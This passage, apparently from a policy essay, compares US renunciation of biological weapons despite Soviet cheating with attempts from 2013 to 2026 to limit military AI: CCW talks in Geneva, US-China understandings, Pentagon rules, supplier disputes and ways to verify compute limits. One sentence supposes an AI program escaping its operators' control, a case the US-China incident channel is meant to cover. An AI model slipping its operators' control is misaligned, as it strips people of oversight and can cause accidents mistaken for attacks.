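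If Soviet leaders thought the Americans were still racing, their conduct is weaker evidence of how they would have responded to restraint they believed in. Their cheating would then fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. But their mistaken belief can explain only part of what happened. After the 1991 visits, officials in Moscow had much better evidence that the American programme was over, and if the State Department is right, Russia has kept its own going for more than thirty years since.

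### What the cheating gained

Nothing suggests that the Soviet Union won any dispute with the United States because of its biological weapons. It could not threaten anyone with them while it denied having them, and it never used them against American forces or cities. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* attributes this lack of use to the weapons' destructive power, and credits the research with some medical benefits, such as wider anthrax vaccination. But the programme was expensive, tied up thousands of the best Soviet biologists and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens.

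The Soviet weapons might have mattered in a total war, where planners apparently intended to use them against cities and bases far behind the front. But germs do not destroy missile silos or submarines, so the United States could still have retaliated with thousands of nuclear warheads. A biological arsenal of its own would have added hardly anything to that threat.

On this view, the United States lost almost nothing by stopping alone. Nixon's advisers thought the country was better off without the weapons whatever its rival did, so its position matched neither of the games in the first section. The United States did not resume its programme even after 1984, when it first formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, or after Pasechnik revealed the scale of the violation.

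That lack of a response also helps to explain why the convention failed to deter cheating. Fourteen years passed between its entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. If each year is one round in the earlier formula for hidden cheating, a government would have needed a *d* of at least 0.95 to prefer honesty, even if it expected its rival to resume the race as soon as the cheating was discovered. The Soviet Union had little reason to expect the United States to do so, which gave it even less reason to be honest.

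### The danger the United States did not see

Critics can reply that the United States was lucky. It underestimated the Soviet programme tenfold, so it could not prepare properly for an attack. It ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and its antibiotics might have failed against some of the resistant Soviet strains.

Nuclear deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. A missile has a visible launch site, but an epidemic may look natural for weeks, and investigators might never trace a few infected travellers or diseased cattle to their source. Scientists took 15 years to publish a convincing account of Sverdlovsk, even though everyone fell ill in one region and a suspicious laboratory stood at the end of the line of cases. Nixon's answer to Safire would have been little use against an attack that the United States could not trace.

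An accident could have been worse than an attack, because Soviet scientists were growing smallpox in bulk, and smallpox spreads from person to person, which anthrax hardly ever does. After 1991 the United States also worried that unemployed specialists and seed cultures might end up in other countries, so it paid many of the specialists to do peaceful research.

These are serious dangers, but most of them would have existed even if Nixon had kept the American programme. Stockpiling more anthrax would not have provided vaccines or identified the source of an outbreak. Continued offensive work might have helped American experts recognise the Soviet programme sooner, but better intelligence and more defensive research, both of which Nixon's decision allowed, could have provided much of that benefit. Renunciation was therefore a smaller mistake, if it was one at all, than believing that the treaty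 had removed most of the danger.

The hope of stopping the spread of biological weapons was only partly fulfilled. American officials suspected four countries of having programmes in 1972 and about ten in 1989. Iraq, which had signed the convention, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War. Still, few governments now defend biological weapons openly, and no army is known to have fought a major campaign with them since 1969. The taboo against these weapons would have been harder to establish if the United States had continued its programme.

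### When one side can stop alone

The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because its nuclear forces would survive any biological attack and could be used to retaliate if the attack was traced. It also gave up very little in conventional war, since its commanders had hardly any use for weapons that take days to work and depend on the weather. The Soviet Union gained no political influence from its arsenal because it had to keep it hidden. These advantages depended on the nature of biological weapons rather than on Soviet honesty.

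A weapon useful in ordinary battle would lack the second of these protections. If a country gave up autonomous drones and its rival secretly perfected them, the rival could use them to sink ships or take territory without killing millions or risking an epidemic. The country that gave them up could lose a campaign before it could build its own.

Nuclear weapons would also protect a country that held back on military AI less than they protected the United States after it renounced biological weapons. They might still deter an attack on the country's cities, but few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a lost naval battle or a captured island. The rival could afterwards show what its drones had done and use them to threaten others, which the Soviet Union could not do with anthrax.

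## Attempts to limit military AI, 2013 to 2026

Governments began discussing limits on autonomous weapons in 2013, when few such weapons existed. By the end of 2026, some drones in Ukraine could steer themselves through the last few hundred metres to a target, but governments still had not agreed on any binding international limit on military AI. Diplomats spent those years drafting rules for all countries. The United States and China made each other a few promises, and the Pentagon and some of its suppliers set rules for themselves.

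### Talks in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies used them widely, and campaigners hoped for an equally early ban on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members asked in 2013 for informal meetings of experts, which took place from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017.

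CCW members decide by consensus, so one country can block what all the others want. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), it was mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel that stopped a majority from opening negotiations on binding rules in December 2021. Two years later the members told the experts to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by the experts' chair in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so the talks could continue without settling whether the rules would be binding.

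The experts did make progress on a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Many warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles in this way, so most proposals would ban only some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest.

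The experts' final report, adopted in September 2026, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on weakening widely supported passages. The final version leaves out ethics, predictability and how countries design and develop the weapons. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, the two governments also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack.

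A treaty that did not cover design and development would be easier for a military power to accept, because the power could build and test autonomous weapons in peacetime and would only have to promise to use them lawfully. Such a treaty would also allow every army to have these weapons ready on the first day of a war.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. A clear majority of members then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on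 AI weapons* that the two countries blocked the proposal.

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
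| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Adopted before 5 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts have two years for this work. They must also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, as Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* reports. The experts now have to produce an instrument, not just its elements as in the 2023 wording. That is some progress, but any member can still block the instrument or prevent it from becoming law.

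Support for binding rules had grown quickly. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

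The opposition had also grown. In December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, but the United States and Israel joined those three in voting against it.

Reports of the Geneva conference differ on the American role. Løvold blames the United States and Russia together for weakening the text. WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said that the Russian delegation stalled deliberately and did not act in good faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible, because both governments opposed binding rules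 but only Russia refused even to "negotiate". Under the consensus rule, one refusal is enough to block an agreement, so the United States risked little by helping to word a text that would not bind it.

The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Both were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which also draws on The Guardian. Yet RBC-Ukraine's summary lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that preferred a voluntary agreement in November. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate a treaty but ready to accept a voluntary agreement instead.

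China abstained in the October vote and then, in Geneva, expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. In 2021 it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Whether China would sign is unknown, because the Russian and American refusals mean it has not had to decide.

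### A treaty among the willing

Countries that want binding rules could write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Such a treaty wouldn't need Russia's consent, and it can affect countries that don't join. The United States never joined the mine treaty but laid almost no antipersonnel mines in the thirty years after the Gulf War.

In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, which Russia had never joined. Russia was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the five governments wanted to be able to mine their own borders. They had accepted the ban when they thought a Russian invasion was unlikely. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, China and the United States would face the same pressure from the start, because drones are already more important in Ukraine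 than mines.

Even voluntary principles have been losing support. Since 2023, governments have held summits on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague. A similar number endorsed the statement from the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

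The A Coruña declaration sets out 20 modest principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, careful testing and training, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. It does not provide for inspectors to check compliance. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved fast.

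Brekelmans's explanation can't be complete, because a country gains hardly any military advantage by refusing to endorse principles that nobody enforces. Testing weapons and keeping a clear chain of command also help the army that does so. The United States probably refused more because it generally disliked international rules on AI and had strained relations with its European allies than because endorsing the declaration would have meant giving up any capability.

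### Promises between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have reached three understandings that bear on military AI, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| | Content | Evidence | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting | Almost nothing |
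| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI safety incidents | Trump and Xi agreed to it at their summit | Whether anyone answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should stay involved in major military decisions | One official's account | Nothing |

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the first of these. Their agreement is a single sentence with no definitions, and neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system. But neither has much reason to cheat. A leader who let a machine decide whether to launch would give up personal control over the most important order a government can give, and would risk a nuclear war through a software error. As with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, each side would probably keep this promise even if the other had not made it.

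The Lima sentence does not address the more likely danger, that a human controls the decision but has little chance to notice an error in an AI's advice. AI may process the warning data, estimate how many missiles are coming and recommend a response, and a president may have only minutes to decide.

The channel for incidents is meant to let one side explain an accident, such as a stray drone or a program that has escaped its operators' control, before the other side treats it as an attack. The American and Soviet governments set up their direct line in 1963 for similar reasons. The channel places no limits on military AI, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

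American delegates told the Geneva conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons at the Asia-Pacific summit that month, according to RBC-Ukraine. The understanding about major military decisions goes further than the Lima sentence because it also covers conventional war. But "major" and "involved" are vague. A general who approves a plan for an air campaign is involved in a major decision, even if software then chooses every target. The United States cited the discussion while declining to support a binding treaty, so the understanding may become a reason to avoid firmer rules.

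### The Pentagon's rules for itself

The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Developers of certain autonomous weapons must get approval from senior officials before development and again before the weapon goes into service, and must show that it works reliably in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

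This is unilateral restraint, because it binds American forces whatever China does. It requires little sacrifice, since commanders don't want weapons that attack the wrong targets either. Unlike a treaty, it also leaves the government free to change its mind.

In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and told officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. It argued that the risks of moving too slowly are greater than those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. It also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add their own restrictions.

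The strategy left the directive in place, but an official who wants more testing now has to justify the delay, whereas before a developer had to show that a new system was reliable enough. Scharre's worry that a schedule would cut testing short for the V-22 applies here too, even though the strategy sets no schedule for weapons themselves.

### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find people and vehicles in drone video with machine learning, and Google became one of its contractors. Google's role became public in March 2018. About 4,000 of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. That June Google announced it would let the contract expire the next year. It also published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

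Maven continued despite the protests, with Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms taking over the work. It grew into the targeting system that US forces used against Iran. Google's withdrawal may have slowed it for a while, though the Pentagon had planned to use several suppliers anyway.

Google dropped the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. By December the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its staff for unclassified work. Google had stayed out of a growing market for seven years while its competitors supplied the Pentagon, and the rivalry with China had become its reason for returning.

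### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was more willing than Google had been to work with the armed forces. In 2025 it accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. But its terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses," and the company refused.

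The Pentagon argued that the law already forbade misuse and that it had no plans for either use. It also said that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the country fights, and that an army can't rely on a supplier who might object in the middle of an operation. This is a serious point about democratic control, since few people would want the chief executive of a software company to have a veto over national defence, even if they agreed with him in this case.

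Amodei replied that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He also argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI, because AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A company may normally refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer can buy from someone else.

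On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The label would prevent defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. For the time being, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not on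 Pentagon contracts.

Other suppliers filled the gap almost at once. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified networks, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on the evening of 27 February. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's limits and had written them into the contract. But the clause it published forbids its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and its Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause seems to add little to what the government had already accepted.

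Anthropic's refusal therefore had no lasting effect on what the United States could do. At most, it delayed the Pentagon by the months needed to replace one model with another of about the same ability. The refusal did more harm to Anthropic itself. But many people learned from the dispute that no American law forbids a fully autonomous weapon, and that awareness may matter more in the long run than the contract did.

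### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei's essay of September 2026 avoids this weakness in principle because it addressed the whole industry. If all the leading companies slowed down, none could take the business that another had given up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but this did not amount to accepting a limit, since companies can agree on the principle and still disagree about how fast is too fast.

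Trump rejected the idea, and Sacks said China had already rejected it. American companies could still slow down by themselves, but agreeing with competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's approval first. Chinese companies, which are trying to catch up and see no emergency, have little reason to join.

His proposal concerned AI models in general and would affect weapons only indirectly. Horowitz's work on adoption suggests that armed forces have years of existing technology to absorb, so slower development of advanced models would not stop them from building autonomous drones. But it would reduce the chance of the sudden leap that makes the argument for racing persuasive.

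The companies could fairly easily check the part of such an agreement that covers released models. Anyone can test a released model, and an examiner with private questions, like those CAISI used for DeepSeek, can measure how much better it is than the last one. But a company can keep its strongest model for internal use, and an outsider would learn of it only from the company, its staff or the results of its research.

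### Why AI is hard to inspect

Inspectors under earlier arms agreements looked for objects that were hard to hide, such as battleships, which took three years to build, and missile silos, which stay in one place. The software that makes a weapon autonomous can't be seen from the outside. An army can copy it to ten thousand drones in an afternoon, delete it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Civilian drones use much the same software to follow a cyclist or inspect a power line.

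Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined why some are easier to control than others. They found that it depends on whether outsiders can tell the military use from the civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, inspectors have to look very closely to detect cheating. The more deeply the technology is built in, the more unrelated secrets a close inspection will reveal.

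| | Confined to a few places | Built into the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Control is easiest | Watching from outside can be enough |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Close inspection is necessary and often tolerable | Close inspection is necessary but reveals too much |

The conditions explain when Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets will be severe. Uranium enrichment belongs in the lower left of the table. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors must go inside. But most countries have no such plant, and the rest have only a few. Biological research is further to the right because companies and hospitals use the same equipment. Governments failed to agree on inspections for it.

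Limits on most military AI would be hard to verify without exposing military secrets. To find out whether a command system could launch attacks without a person, an inspector would have to read its code, which would also reveal how the army finds targets, what its sensors can detect and where an attacker might break in. The rest of the evidence would be spread across the computers of private companies, most of which do no military work.

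Both conditions depend on what an agreement limits, so negotiators have some influence over whether they are met. For example, a data centre with a hundred thousand advanced chips is far easier to find than a targeting program.

### Counting weapons

Arms control has traditionally limited the number of weapons. Such limits could work for large uncrewed systems such as robotic warships, submarines and combat aircraft, which satellites can photograph in port or on airfields. These systems are expensive and take months or years to build, so a rival would have time to respond to a violation.

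A limit on small autonomous drones would be hard to verify. Ukraine makes millions of small drones a year, many in small workshops with commercial parts. If a treaty allowed 100,000 autonomous drones, inspectors would have to find all the others and prove that none of them could attack without a pilot. Even then, a software update could give a drone that ability overnight. A limit on all small drones would avoid the need to check for autonomy, but no army that has watched the war in Ukraine is likely to accept one, and farmers and film crews own millions more.

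Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told the American broadcaster NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make some autonomous weapons, according to the magazine Mother Jones. She was arguing for rules, but her point also suggests that rules on possession would be much harder to enforce than those for nuclear weapons.

### Keeping a person in control

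The Geneva talks mostly concern a different kind of limit, which allows the weapons but requires a person to control them. Such a rule is probably the most valuable one for civilians, but it is also the hardest to check, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of what its sensors saw and what its operator ordered, and the army would hand over a digital fingerprint of the record at the time. If someone later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. The army would reveal secrets only about the attacks under investigation. But the method works only for weapons fitted with the recorder, and inspectors may not be able to tell from battlefield wreckage which weapons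 had one.

Jamming makes the rule hard to keep. A pilot can't approve an attack after losing contact with the drone, which is why both armies in Ukraine want drones that can finish an attack alone. If Ukraine followed such a rule and Russia did not, Ukraine's drones would miss more often, and probably much more often, judging by Bondar's hit rates for drones that steer themselves over the last stretch. In those cases the pilot had already chosen the target. A rule could permit that much autonomy, but it would then allow nearly all the software needed for more.

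In one respect, though, a rule about use is safer to accept than a ban on a weapon. An enemy could break the rule almost instantly, but a country that followed it could have the necessary software ready and switch to autonomous attacks within hours or days of discovering the violation. The first use might still decide a battle, particularly at sea, where a navy could lose ships it would need years to replace, but it would be less likely to decide a campaign between two large armies. This suggests that countries could accept the risk of promising human control even without good verification, provided they kept the means to respond. It also suggests that Russia and the United States have reasons for objecting to the Geneva proposals beyond the fear of being cheated.

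### Limits on computing sites

Large computing sites offer the best prospects for inspection. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Its cooling equipment and power lines are visible from space, so a government could count such sites much as it once counted missile silos.

Satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, so an agreement would also need a way to distinguish a forbidden training run from weather forecasts or ordinary use by customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced those weights. The inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check the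 owner's claim.

Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a cheater uses 5 percent of its chips for a secret run, each chip the inspectors pick has a 95 percent chance of not having been used in it. Checking 60 chips would therefore detect the run about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that the run leaves traces on every chip it uses. Engineers would have to build chips that their owners, including governments with excellent hackers, could not tamper with.

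Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, because inspectors can't sample what they don't know about. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. An agreement that began with each side declaring its chips would start with a large amount of computing power in dispute. Inspectors would need records from the few factories that make advanced chips and their memory, and those records would be far better for new chips than for old ones.

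Such a limit would also cover only part of military AI. It could slow the development of the most capable models, and so the acceleration of research that premise 2 depends on, but it would not affect a drone's guidance software, which runs on a cheap chip. Better methods would let developers do more with the same computing power, so the limit would have to become stricter every few years, and each revision would need a new agreement.

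The two governments would then have to agree on the level of any limit. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, so it would lose more from an equal limit, while a freeze at present levels would keep China in second place. The Kaiser's government refused Churchill's naval holiday partly because it would have kept Germany second, and a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind. China might accept a limit on the largest training runs more readily than one on the total number of chips, since it could keep building data centres for other work.

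A country that wanted to break a limit on training runs could move its chips from civilian work to a forbidden run within days. The other side could do the same, and if the United States kept its advantage in chips, it would recover faster than China could pull ahead. Britain recovered this way in 1909, using the shipyards it had kept open.
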